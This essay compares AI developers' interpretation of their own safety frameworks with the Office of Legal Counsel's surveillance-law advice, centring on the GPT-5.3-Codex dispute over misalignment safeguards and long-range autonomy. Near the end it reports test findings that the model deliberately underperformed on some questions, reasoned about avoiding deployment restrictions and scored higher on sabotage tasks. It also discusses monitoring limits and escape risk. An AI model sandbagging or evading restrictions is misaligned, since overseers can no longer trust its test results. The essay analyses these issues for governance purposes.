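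One test of a word's elasticity is whether it excludes anything. The government read "relevant" so broadly that it excluded almost no call records. OpenAI's High level has excluded several models, including GPT-5.2-Codex, so that term has some meaning. "Sufficiently minimize" must at least rule out releasing a High model with no safeguards, but it is hard to name a set of safeguards that the words alone would exclude.

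The burden of proof also differs. Under Section 215, the government had to show a judge reasonable grounds for believing that the records were relevant. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't say who bears the burden when the company decides whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a decision it makes by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In practice, OpenAI tends to treat doubtful models as High, which leaves the burden on anyone who thinks the model is harmless. For safeguards, the framework itself puts the burden on those who favor deployment, since the Safety Advisory Group must be "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient before it recommends deployment. As written, this test is stricter than reasonable grounds, but no judge applies it, and company leaders can reject the group's recommendation.

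Courts had also spent decades interpreting "relevant" in subpoena cases. Their decisions did not restrain the FISC, but the oversight board and the appeals court could compare the FISC's reading with them. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is its own earlier system cards. That record is short, and the tests keep changing. OpenAI introduced the Cyber Range in April 2025 and has expanded it in three system cards since. It also revised its set of capture-the-flag puzzles in July 2025. These changes probably improved the tests, but they make it hard to compare a new decision with an old one. OpenAI has promised to publish its reasons for major deployments, but not to follow its earlier readings or to explain when it departs from them.

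### What do the companies actually promise?

The firmest duties in the Preparedness Framework are procedural. It commits OpenAI to running automated evaluations on every covered model before deployment and sending the results to the Safety Advisory Group. For major deployments, OpenAI must also publish what it tested and why it went ahead, although it may redact or summarise this information. Whether OpenAI releases a dangerous model depends on the framework's elastic wording and on the company's leaders.

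The critic concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not state how sure the company must be that its safeguards work. This is one person's close reading, without a scoring scheme, and the critic considers OpenAI untrustworthy on safety in general. Still, the critic credits version 2 with a more sensible structure, a wide scope, and serious attention to the risk that a model used inside the company might act against its developer's wishes.

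The post also describes a firm promise that OpenAI loosened. In the earlier version, OpenAI wrote that qualified, independent third parties would audit its evaluation results. Version 2 provides for outside evaluation only where OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it. According to the critic, OpenAI had ignored the old commitment, so the new wording is "weaker but more honest". That description is fair, and it shows a limit of firm wording, since a developer that does not keep a precise promise can replace it with a vague one that is much harder to break.

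Anthropic has changed the kind of promise it makes. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set capability levels and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate protections in time. Anthropic (2026) released a substantially different third version in February, saying it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

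*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day, predicts that the move away from "hard commitments" will upset some people. It points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions had also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself. The exceptions therefore made the old text more elastic than it looked, and fewer people tend to remember the exceptions than the promise.

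Much of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, concerns Risk Reports, which are published assessments of the dangers from the company's models, and how outsiders review them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning known ways in which the company's models act against its intentions, is "low", and that severe misalignment which is both pervasive and unknown is "very unlikely". These words are no more precise than "acceptable". But Anthropic breaks the argument into numbered claims and supporting claims, so a reader who disagrees can say which one is wrong.

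Anthropic also amends its policy often and publishes past versions on the policy's web page, with marked-up copies that show the changes (Anthropic, 2026). A company that can easily change its text has less need to stretch the meaning of the old wording, but outsiders cannot rely on any one version for long. Version 3.2 took effect on 29 April 2026, and version 3.3 replaced it less than four weeks later. The August report lists new thresholds for the automation of AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since the previous report.

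### Would precise words work better?

There is a serious case for vague wording. *The governance misspecification problem* argues that rules for new technology often fail because they rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the rule's actual goal. The article takes the idea from AI research. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that it would collect them by racing. Instead, it drove in circles and repeatedly collected the same bonuses, which scored more than racing, and it never finished the course.

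Legal proxies go wrong in similar ways, and sometimes go out of date. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" to keep them away from countries that might use them to design nuclear weapons. In 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon caught up, and the government raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then people could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a limit at any level achieved little. The government kept using theoretical operations per second as its measure until 2006.

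Companies can also design products around a precise limit. When the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its two leading chips to fall within the rules and sold those instead. A year later the government banned exports of the modified chips too.

An AI framework built on benchmark scores would face both problems. Suppose that in April 2025 OpenAI had defined High as solving 80 per cent of the Cyber Range. The definition would have covered only that month's scenarios and not the harder ones the company added later. A developer could also have trained a model to do badly on those scenarios, or stopped testing at 79 per cent. The definition could also overstate the danger, since a model might solve every scenario and still be harmless against a well-defended bank.

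The science of measurement is also immature. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower limit on what a model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says it wants to work towards safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in the aviation and nuclear industries. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it had said it needed a broader approach than its current framework. That is some evidence that even a loosely worded framework can go out of date within 16 months.

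These are good reasons not to write a benchmark score permanently into a framework, but they don't justify leaving the current meaning of its words unstated. The remedies in *The governance misspecification problem* include stating a rule's purpose in its text, admitting that a proxy is only a proxy, reviewing it often and updating it quickly. The article praises one very general rule, the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws agreements "in restraint of trade". But American judges have spent more than a century explaining in published decisions what that phrase covers.

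OpenAI already has part of what it would need to do something similar. Its automated evaluations come with "indicative thresholds", scores that the company sets before testing as a sign that a model may have reached a given level. These scores give the framework's elastic words a more exact meaning. OpenAI could choose new scores for each model and tell outsiders what they are, without fixing them in the framework. The US government had to raise its supercomputer limit six times in seven years, but exporters could always look up the current figure.

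## Who decides what the words mean, and how do AI developers' interpreters compare with the Office of Legal Counsel?

The dispute over "relevant" eventually reached a court, but many legal questions inside the US government never do. When a president wants to know whether he may order a new kind of surveillance, nobody outside the government knows enough to sue. Officials need an answer before they act, and they usually get it from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC).

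The Attorney General has by law been the government's legal adviser since 1789 and delegates much of this work to the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), a memorandum to the office's lawyers, describes OLC's advice as "controlling". Courts will probably never rule on many of the questions OLC receives, so its answer "may effectively be the final word". *The Office of Legal Counsel*, a law review article, also says OLC has the "final say" on what the president and his agencies can legally do. That is about right for the agencies, but a president can overrule OLC, as one did in 2004.

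Courts do not enforce OLC opinions. Agencies follow them partly because the president expects them to and can dismiss most agency heads. If the law protects an agency's head from dismissal, OLC will not issue an opinion until the agency promises in writing to follow it.

An OLC opinion also protects the people who act on it, because the Justice Department brings federal prosecutions and is very unlikely to prosecute officials for something it told them was legal. This protection can last even after OLC withdraws the opinion. In April 2009, Attorney General Eric Holder said the department would not prosecute intelligence officers who had relied in good faith on its interrogation advice, although OLC had by then withdrawn much of that advice.

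### What OLC promises

The Volokh Conspiracy's *OLC's "Best Practices" In Giving Legal Advice* recounts that OLC first set out its working methods in a memorandum in May 2005, when leaked national security opinions had made the office controversial. Nineteen former OLC lawyers had also responded to the torture memoranda with ten principles for the office, which Johnsen (2007) recommended to Congress as a starting point for reform. OLC updated its 2005 memorandum in 2010.

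It tells OLC's lawyers to give their best understanding of the law, even when that gets in the administration's way, and not to write an advocate's defence of an agency's plans. At least two lawyers work on each formal opinion. Another senior lawyer, who did not supervise the draft, then reviews it along with the key documents, and the draft goes to the head of the office and often to the other deputies. The lawyers should give "great weight" to OLC's past opinions and not depart from them lightly.

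The memorandum also allows for some opposing argument. An agency that wants an opinion normally has to send its own legal analysis, and if two agencies disagree, each sends one and can reply to the other. OLC must address all reasonable counterarguments, including those that no agency has raised. But everyone who takes part works for the executive branch, so when the question is whether the government may read people's emails, the people who wrote them don't submit an analysis.

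OLC promises to publish its significant opinions by default. It makes exceptions for classified information, law enforcement and confidential advice, and its argument for the last is fairly good. An agency may ask about a plan and drop it when OLC says it is illegal. If OLC published every such exchange, agencies would be slower to ask, and some would go ahead without asking. OLC does rule out withholding an opinion just to avoid embarrassment or to hide mistakes in its reasoning.

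These are instructions from the head of OLC to its staff, and an outsider cannot sue if OLC skips the second review. They describe what the office regards as its traditional practice, but OLC had departed from most of them in its advice on one surveillance programme before anyone wrote them down.

### One lawyer's reading

This programme, under which the NSA began collecting telephone records in October 2001, also let the agency intercept some international calls and emails without a court order. The inspectors general, or internal investigators, of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reviewed the whole programme and interviewed about 200 people. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) is the main public account of how the legal advice came about.

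The obvious legal obstacle was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created the FISC. FISA makes it a crime for officials to carry out electronic surveillance that no statute authorises, and Congress wrote it to be the only legal route to electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

John Yoo, a deputy at OLC, wrote the first opinion directly supporting the programme. It was dated 2 November 2001, after the programme had begun. Yoo acknowledged that FISA "purports to be the exclusive statutory means" for this surveillance, but argued that reading it that way would unconstitutionally infringe the president's powers. He reasoned that the statute had to be read as leaving the president's national security searches alone unless Congress had clearly stated that it meant to restrict them, and he thought Congress had not. On this view FISA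 was only a "safe harbor", a procedure that made surveillance safe from legal challenge but that the president did not have to use.

Yoo left out a section of FISA that is strong evidence against his reading. It allows surveillance without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. If the statute did not restrict the president in wartime, he would not need a 15-day exemption from it. Yoo also did not discuss *Youngstown*, a leading decision on what a president may do without Congress. In that 1952 case, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. OLC's later lawyers relied on the decision when they reconsidered Yoo's work.

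Unlike the word "relevant", FISA's wording was fairly precise, and Yoo got round it by using a rule of interpretation that courts and officials should avoid readings which make a statute unconstitutional. Lawyers use this rule routinely, but it is very powerful when used by someone who also takes a very broad view of the president's constitutional powers.

### Who could read it

Bush personally decided which officials outside the NSA's operations could know about the programme. Until Yoo left in May 2003, only three people in the Justice Department outside the FBI knew about it: Yoo, Attorney General John Ashcroft and James Baker, the department's counsel for intelligence policy. Jay Bybee, who ran OLC and was Yoo's superior for most of that time, was not one of them. He told the inspectors general that he learned from the news media that Yoo had worked on the programme. No second deputy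 reviewed the opinion, because none of the other deputies knew about it.

Ashcroft approved the first presidential authorisation as legal on the day he learned of the programme. No law required his signature. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, explained that the signature reassured the NSA, which was doing something it had not done before, and the companies helping it. He also thought it would be politically useful if Congress or an inspector general ever looked into the programme.

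The NSA's lawyers had to rely on that signature without seeing the argument behind it. According to notes on a leaked draft report by the NSA's inspector general in emptywheel's *Working Thread NSA IG Report* (2013), the agency's general counsel asked to read the opinion and was refused. The vice president's counsel, David Addington, read him a few paragraphs over a secure telephone line. On 8 December 2003, the NSA's inspector general and its deputy general counsel tried again to see it, at a meeting with a Justice Department official about an upcoming audit. According to the draft, as quoted by the digital rights group EFF, Addington "unexpectedly attended the meeting" and refused, saying any request had to come directly from the NSA's director.

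The NSA went ahead anyway. According to a passage of the draft quoted in Daily Kos' *They don't need no stinking memos*, a scathing post on a partisan blog, the agency's director, lawyers and inspector general agreed that they did not need to see the early opinions to carry out the president's order, though seeing them would have helped. But the NSA's lawyers knew how the programme worked, so they were the people most likely to notice that Yoo had described parts of it wrongly.

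The president renewed the programme about every 45 days. Each time, OLC advised the Attorney General whether the terrorist threat was still serious enough to make the searches reasonable. CIA analysts wrote the threat assessment, at first without knowing what it was for. A senior CIA aide then added a paragraph, originally supplied by a White House official, stating that terrorists could attack the United States again and intended to, and recommending renewal. If the case for renewal looked weak, CIA lawyers asked the analysts for more material. Staff who later took over the work called these documents the "scary memos", and no CIA director ever declined to sign one.

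The inspectors general found the later assessments reasonable and well supported, and plenty of evidence showed that al-Qaeda was dangerous. But the arrangement was better suited to producing renewals than to testing whether they were needed.

### The 2004 review

Patrick Philbin, who succeeded Yoo as adviser on the programme, took concerns about the opinions to Ashcroft in August 2003. Jack Goldsmith became head of OLC in October, and Philbin persuaded Addington to let Goldsmith see the opinions. The two lawyers noticed the missing wartime provision and found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. They advised Ashcroft to keep approving the programme while they wrote a new analysis, so the activities they doubted continued for several more months.

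The lawyers first looked for a better argument for the same conclusion. Shortly after the September 2001 attacks, Congress had authorised the president to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The lawyers thought this could cover intercepting al-Qaeda's calls, but they could not make it cover everything else.

On 4 March 2004 Ashcroft agreed with their assessment, and later that day he went into hospital with severe pancreatitis. His deputy, James Comey, took over his powers. The authorisation was due to expire on 11 March. Gonzales asked Goldsmith for a letter confirming that Yoo's opinions "covered the program". According to Philbin, Gonzales wanted only confirmation that the old opinions had found the programme legal, not a new opinion. The lawyers checked and decided that Yoo's opinions could not support activities not described in them. Gonzales then proposed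 a 30-day extension, and Goldsmith refused. Vice President Dick Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives.

On the evening of 10 March, Gonzales and the president's chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the authorisation to Ashcroft's bedside. Ashcroft restated his legal objections and added that Comey, not he, was the Attorney General. Bush signed the next morning, with Gonzales certifying the authorisation in place of the Justice Department. The new text asserted that the president's powers as commander in chief displaced any conflicting law, including FISA.

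Gonzales told Goldsmith that the president had now interpreted the law and that the Justice Department should not contradict him. Goldsmith accepted this, and on 12 March he advised Comey in a one-page memorandum that the president's determination bound the whole executive branch, including the Office of Legal Counsel.

But Comey and Goldsmith had drafted resignation letters, and other senior officials were considering resigning. Robert Mueller, the FBI director, told Bush that same day that he might resign if he had to keep the FBI in the programme without the Attorney General's agreement. On 17 March Bush changed some activities and ended others that the department considered unlawful. One of them was the bulk collection of internet metadata, which the FISC later approved. Goldsmith and Philbin finished a new 108-page opinion on 6 May, and the NSA was allowed to read it.

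The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that relying on one lawyer was "extraordinary and inappropriate." The inspector general also found that the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was, at a minimum, factually flawed, and that the White House's limits on access kept the department from doing its job. Yoo, Ashcroft, Addington and Card did not give interviews, so the account of the crisis rests heavily on the lawyers who objected and on notes from the time, although Gonzales gave his side.

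The office failed for nearly two and a half years and then corrected itself. No court or newspaper forced it to, because the programme was still secret. The correction was limited, since Goldsmith replaced one secret opinion with another that still allowed the interceptions. It also depended heavily on luck. Yoo happened to leave, his successors happened to read his work sceptically, and several officials were willing to give up their jobs. Goldsmith could check Yoo's reasoning only because Yoo had written it down.

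### OpenAI's interpreters

OpenAI's nearest equivalent of OLC is the Safety Advisory Group. It judges test results, safeguards and doubtful cases of coverage, and approves the company's accounts of how severe harm could occur. It has also settled the meaning of disputed words, including in a contested decision about how far GPT-5.3-Codex could act on its own.

The group advises "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. Leadership can also decide without the group, which the framework says does not have the ability to "filibuster". The framework does not name the members. In April 2025 the company said that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for about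 two months, though it expects the chair to rotate.

The chief executive, Sam Altman, therefore chooses the people who advise him on whether a model is safe to release, and may then disregard their advice. A president has much the same power over OLC, except that the Senate must confirm its head. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, which a sceptical successor could then review. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, and can report suspected violations of the framework. They have far more access than NSA lawyers had to Yoo's opinion, although a summary might omit a flawed step in the argument.

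The Safety and Security Committee sits above leadership and can review decisions and ask for reports. The board can reverse a decision if necessary. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Altman left the committee in 2024. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it, and in September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since worked on AI safety for the US government. The foundation described him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

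The committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, and there is some evidence that it uses these powers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, points to Kolter's testimony in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, which revealed that the committee had delayed model releases. OLC has no comparable body above it. The closest are the congressional intelligence committees, which can complain about a programme but cannot immediately stop it. However, Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, so the two are not wholly separate. The committee must also notice that someone has made a reading before it can correct that reading.

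The staff who prepare the evidence also matter, and their position became less clear in 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to the same arrangements for deployment decisions and adds a procedure for changing the text. The company's lawyers oversee updates, and OpenAI presents material ones to the Safety and Security Committee and publishes them, with its reasons, within 30 days. A new reading of the existing text is not an update, so it doesn't require any of these steps. Anyone at the company who wanted looser limits on a particular model would find it faster and less public to reinterpret a word than to change it.

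### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic openly assigned judgement calls about how to interpret and apply the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy as a whole. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the post in October 2024. He and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided together whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate.

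If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before acting. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors, which makes them more independent than anyone at OLC, but under the 2025 policy they were told of the decision and did not make it. The officer alone could interpret the policy, although changing its text required the board's approval after consultation with the trust, and OpenAI's procedure has the same gap.

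Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in letting people argue with it in public. In October 2025 it published a trial report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, with reviews by one of its own teams and by METR. Both reviews accepted the main conclusion but criticised parts of the argument. The Risk Reports under its 2026 policy are similar.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for staff to draw up a response plan when tests suggested that a model was close to a dangerous level of ability, and for a corporate body to approve it. The framework gave three examples of such bodies: the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. In April 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the first, while Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who worked on responsibility,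 chaired the second. Because the councils were only examples, an outsider could not tell in advance which of them would decide what a threshold meant, or which would prevail if they disagreed.

### The interpreters side by side

| | OLC (2010 practices) | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 policy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President chooses the head, Senate confirms | Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms | Officer is a member of staff |
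| Independence from those who want a yes | President can dismiss the head | Group advises the chief executive who appoints it | Chief executive is one of two deciders |
| Written reasons | Signed opinions, but also oral and email advice | Group's decisions and reasoning | Reports on capabilities and safeguards |
| Use of precedent | "Great weight" to past opinions | No stated rule | No stated rule |
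| Who may read the decision | Agency that asked; public if OLC publishes | Board committee; summaries for staff on request and for the public at major launches | Board and trust; summaries for staff and public |
| Anyone arguing the other side | Rival agencies, if there is a dispute | Outside experts, if the group wants them | Internal teams; sometimes outside experts |
| On disagreement | President can overrule OLC | Leadership can overrule the group, and the board can overrule leadership | Chief executive and officer decide; board oversees |

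The developers do better than OLC on who can read the decision, and OpenAI also does better on who can overrule it, but they are weaker on precedent. Goldsmith had to explain in 108 pages why he was departing from Yoo's analysis, partly because OLC's lawyers give weight to earlier opinions. A Safety Advisory Group with new members could read "meaningful" more loosely than last year's group did without saying so.

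Neither OLC nor the developers have anyone whose regular job is to argue for the stricter reading. OLC comes closer when two agencies disagree, but the surveillance programme was so secret that no second agency could take part. OpenAI's group is probably least likely to ask for an independent opinion when it is in a hurry or already knows what leadership wants.

The people involved also face different legal risks. NSA staff who carried out unlawful surveillance may have been committing a crime, so they had a strong reason to want a lawyer's signature, and the Justice Department could threaten to withhold it. An OpenAI engineer who helps release a model under a doubtful reading of the framework does not risk prison for misreading it. The Safety Advisory Group's approval therefore matters less, and its refusal is easier to ignore.

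### Why keep the interpreter inside?

The best reason to let AI developers interpret their own commitments is their technical knowledge. To decide whether a simulated network was "reasonably hardened", someone has to know how the simulation worked, how the model got in, and what a real company's defences look like. A judge would need weeks of expert evidence to learn what OpenAI's own security staff already know. The people who ran the tests may also know that a poor score came from a broken tool rather than a weak model.

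Yoo's case complicates this argument. He worked inside the government and had clearance for the programme, but still got the facts wrong because the people who understood the technology could not read what he wrote. Being inside an organisation helps an interpreter only if the organisation lets the relevant people talk to each other. An AI developer therefore has reason to show the engineers who ran the tests the full reasoning, not only a summary.

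Speed is another advantage, most clearly when the interpreter uses it to stop something. OpenAI published its warning that Astra might be Critical the day after reaching that conclusion, and was already pausing internal work on the model that did not meet the company's stricter security rules. Goldsmith and Philbin needed about nine months from the first complaint to the final opinion, and an outside body that had to obtain documents and hear arguments would probably not be much faster. By then, the model might no longer be on the market. But quick decisions can also be bad ones. Ashcroft approved the surveillance programme within a day of hearing about it, and a developer under pressure from a rival could approve a release just as quickly.

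Internal interpreters can also see secrets that a company has good reason to keep. A full explanation of why a model counts as Critical might describe the attacks it carried out, and a full account of its safeguards would help people get around them. OLC's argument about confidential advice also applies, since staff who expect every question to become public may stop asking whether a plan breaks the framework.

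These are reasons to limit who sees the evidence, but they apply much less to the interpretation itself. OpenAI could disclose that it reads "hardened" to mean a network with active defenders without telling anyone how to attack one. Publishing Yoo's reading of FISA might have hinted at the programme, but the White House could have shown it to the head of OLC and the NSA's general counsel, who were both already trusted with the nation's secrets. An AI developer can disclose its interpretations more easily, because the public already knows that it tests models for dangerous abilities.

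## Did OpenAI reread its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex?

OpenAI disclosed one interpretation of its framework on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In a short note in the model's system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that some wording in its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous. The wording could be read as requiring safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's wishes) whenever the company's own staff use a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without human direction. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High but believed that it lacked this autonomy, so whether the company had kept its commitment depended on which reading was correct.

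The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for *Fortune* five days after the release, in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI told her it was "confident in our compliance". Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release.

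### The wording in dispute

The requirement comes from a table in the Preparedness Framework. For each dangerous ability, OpenAI gives the capability threshold in one column, the harm that could follow in the next, and the safeguards in the last. In shortened form, the row for High in cybersecurity looks like this:

| Capability threshold | Associated risk of severe harm | Risk-specific safeguard guidelines |
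|---|---|---|
| The model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. | Attackers could gain an advantage over defenders. Also, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could get past OpenAI's own technical controls could undermine the company's handling of all other risks. | Require High-standard security controls. Require safeguards against misuse for external deployment. Require safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Contribute to better cyberdefence. |

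The middle column mentions autonomy and the right-hand column does not. OpenAI does not explain in the framework whether a condition in its description of a risk also limits the safeguards listed beside it.

Two other passages are relevant. One is a table of "Research Categories", abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track as formally as cybersecurity. They include long-range autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for a serious harm such as a cyberattack, without human direction. This includes deceiving people when the attack depends on it. Beside the definition is an instruction to require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. Taken alone, this instruction covers every High model. But it appears in the row for long-range autonomy, so it more naturally applies to High models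 that also have that ability. The column is headed "Potential response", so it is also unclear whether OpenAI had committed to following the instruction.

The other passage lists five claims that OpenAI could make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Four concern the model's values, its obedience to instructions, human and automated oversight, and limits on what it can reach. The fifth is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". According to an appendix, the evidence for this claim would be tests of long-range autonomy showing that the model cannot act alone in the way OpenAI fears.

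### Three readings

On the strictest reading, which is also the plainest reading of the right-hand column, OpenAI must protect itself against misalignment whenever its staff use a High cybersecurity model on a large scale. OpenAI made large-scale internal deployment the only condition, though it could easily have added another. It also seems to have singled out cybersecurity deliberately. A High rating in biology requires security controls and safeguards against misuse, and one in AI self-improvement requires only security controls. Cybersecurity is the only area where a High rating also requires safeguards against misalignment, presumably because a model that is good at hacking might hack its way past its developer's controls.

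The difficulty is that the column lists "risk-specific" safeguards, and the only risk in the row that involves a misaligned model is the one that mentions autonomy. Autonomy matters there because a model that stops every few minutes for instructions has little opportunity to escape. The list of claims also lets OpenAI answer the worry about misalignment without adding any protections, by showing that a model can't act alone, which the strictest reading doesn't allow.

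OpenAI reads the requirement as applying only to High models that also have long-range autonomy. This reading explains the phrase "in conjunction with" and fits the table of research categories. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* listed misalignment safeguards among the things a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger. A footnote added that they might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy, and that the framework was unclear about this. The critic who wrote it distrusted OpenAI and had no reason to invent an excuse for the company, so the footnote is the best evidence that the ambiguity was real, although the critic thought the stricter reading more likely.

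The list of claims is a serious problem for OpenAI's reading. If only models with long-range autonomy need misalignment safeguards, OpenAI would never need to claim that a model lacks such autonomy, because that model would already be exempt. Lawyers usually avoid readings that make part of a document redundant. OpenAI could reply, correctly, that the appendix presents the claims only as examples, but it chose to list this one first.

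A third reading accounts for more of the text. Under it, OpenAI would have to make a case that each High cybersecurity model in large-scale internal use is safe from misalignment, and evidence that the model cannot act alone could be that case. OpenAI would have to present it in a Safeguards Report, its written assessment of the safeguards and the remaining risk, for the Safety Advisory Group to judge. If the model were harmless, OpenAI would not have to build expensive protections, but it would still have to make the case.

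The third reading has two weaknesses. OpenAI never stated it in one place, so a reader has to assemble it from passages more than a dozen pages apart. It also narrows the effect of the instruction about long-range autonomy, because if every High cybersecurity model already needs a report, the instruction adds a duty only for biology and self-improvement. But the instruction still has some effect, and I see no other reading under which all three passages have a purpose.

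OpenAI might have defended itself on these terms. The system card discusses internal deployment in a part that summarises an internal Safeguards Report, and the Safety Advisory Group had considered the model's autonomy. But OpenAI did not claim to have made a full case. It wrote that it had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only asynchronously, meaning that the monitoring reviews a model's actions afterwards and cannot stop them as they happen. OpenAI conceded that such monitoring would therefore not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal deployment. This judgement was fairly strict, since the framework lists asynchronous monitoring among the measures that could support a claim of good oversight. OpenAI's main remaining defence was the model's supposed lack of autonomy.

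### Could the model work alone?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities based on proxy evaluations", and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had neither robust tests nor a settled threshold for long-range autonomy, though it had promised in April 2025 to invest in such tests. The one proxy it named was TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks through a computer's command line. Because OpenAI had not settled on a threshold, no score on that test could show that a model was safely below one.

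The card contains some good evidence for OpenAI's view. The model had failed all the multi-stage attacks that Irregular, the outside security lab, tested it on. Irregular also found that the model often asked for hints or gave up, despite instructions not to, and that testers then had to restart it. A model that needs restarting this often is probably not ready to run a long attack by itself.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a different experience when it used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for unknown flaws in software. It found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. To work for that long, the model relied on compaction, which condenses its earlier work so that it can continue past its memory limit.

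CAISI's report shows the model's stamina, which is only part of long-range autonomy. CAISI's experts may have guided the model, and examining software is easier than attacking a company that is defending itself. But stamina is what short tests are most likely to miss. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model had to use an unreliable connection to control a computer it had broken into, and it kept trying different channels until it found some that worked. OpenAI had not seen an earlier model do this reliably.

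OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its framework's main example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack that no human directs. The two abilities are not identical, because an attack may also require deceiving people, and a single successful operation need not cause severe harm. Still, since OpenAI could not rule out the first ability, it had little basis for confidence that the model lacked the second.

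OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of that capability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even on its own reading of the framework. The precautions it took mostly affected customers, whereas those it omitted would have applied to its own engineers' work. This somewhat supports the claim that interpreters drift towards readings that suit them, although one decision can't establish a pattern.

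Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage other AI systems, for instance by planting hidden weaknesses in them. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. It also found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A developer that relies on a model's failures in tests therefore needs to know that the model was trying. Apollo found little covert deception overall. The sabotage tasks were short and Apollo had told the model to carry them out, so they do not show that it would sabotage anything on its own initiative.

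The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model already led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is weaker evidence than CAISI's, since a model can outperform all its rivals and still fall short of OpenAI's definition. But the group was right that OpenAI's case was unproven, because the published evidence does not establish whether the model had long-range autonomy. This uncertainty helps OpenAI if the safeguards apply only to models with proven autonomy, but its defence fails if it had to show that the model lacked it.

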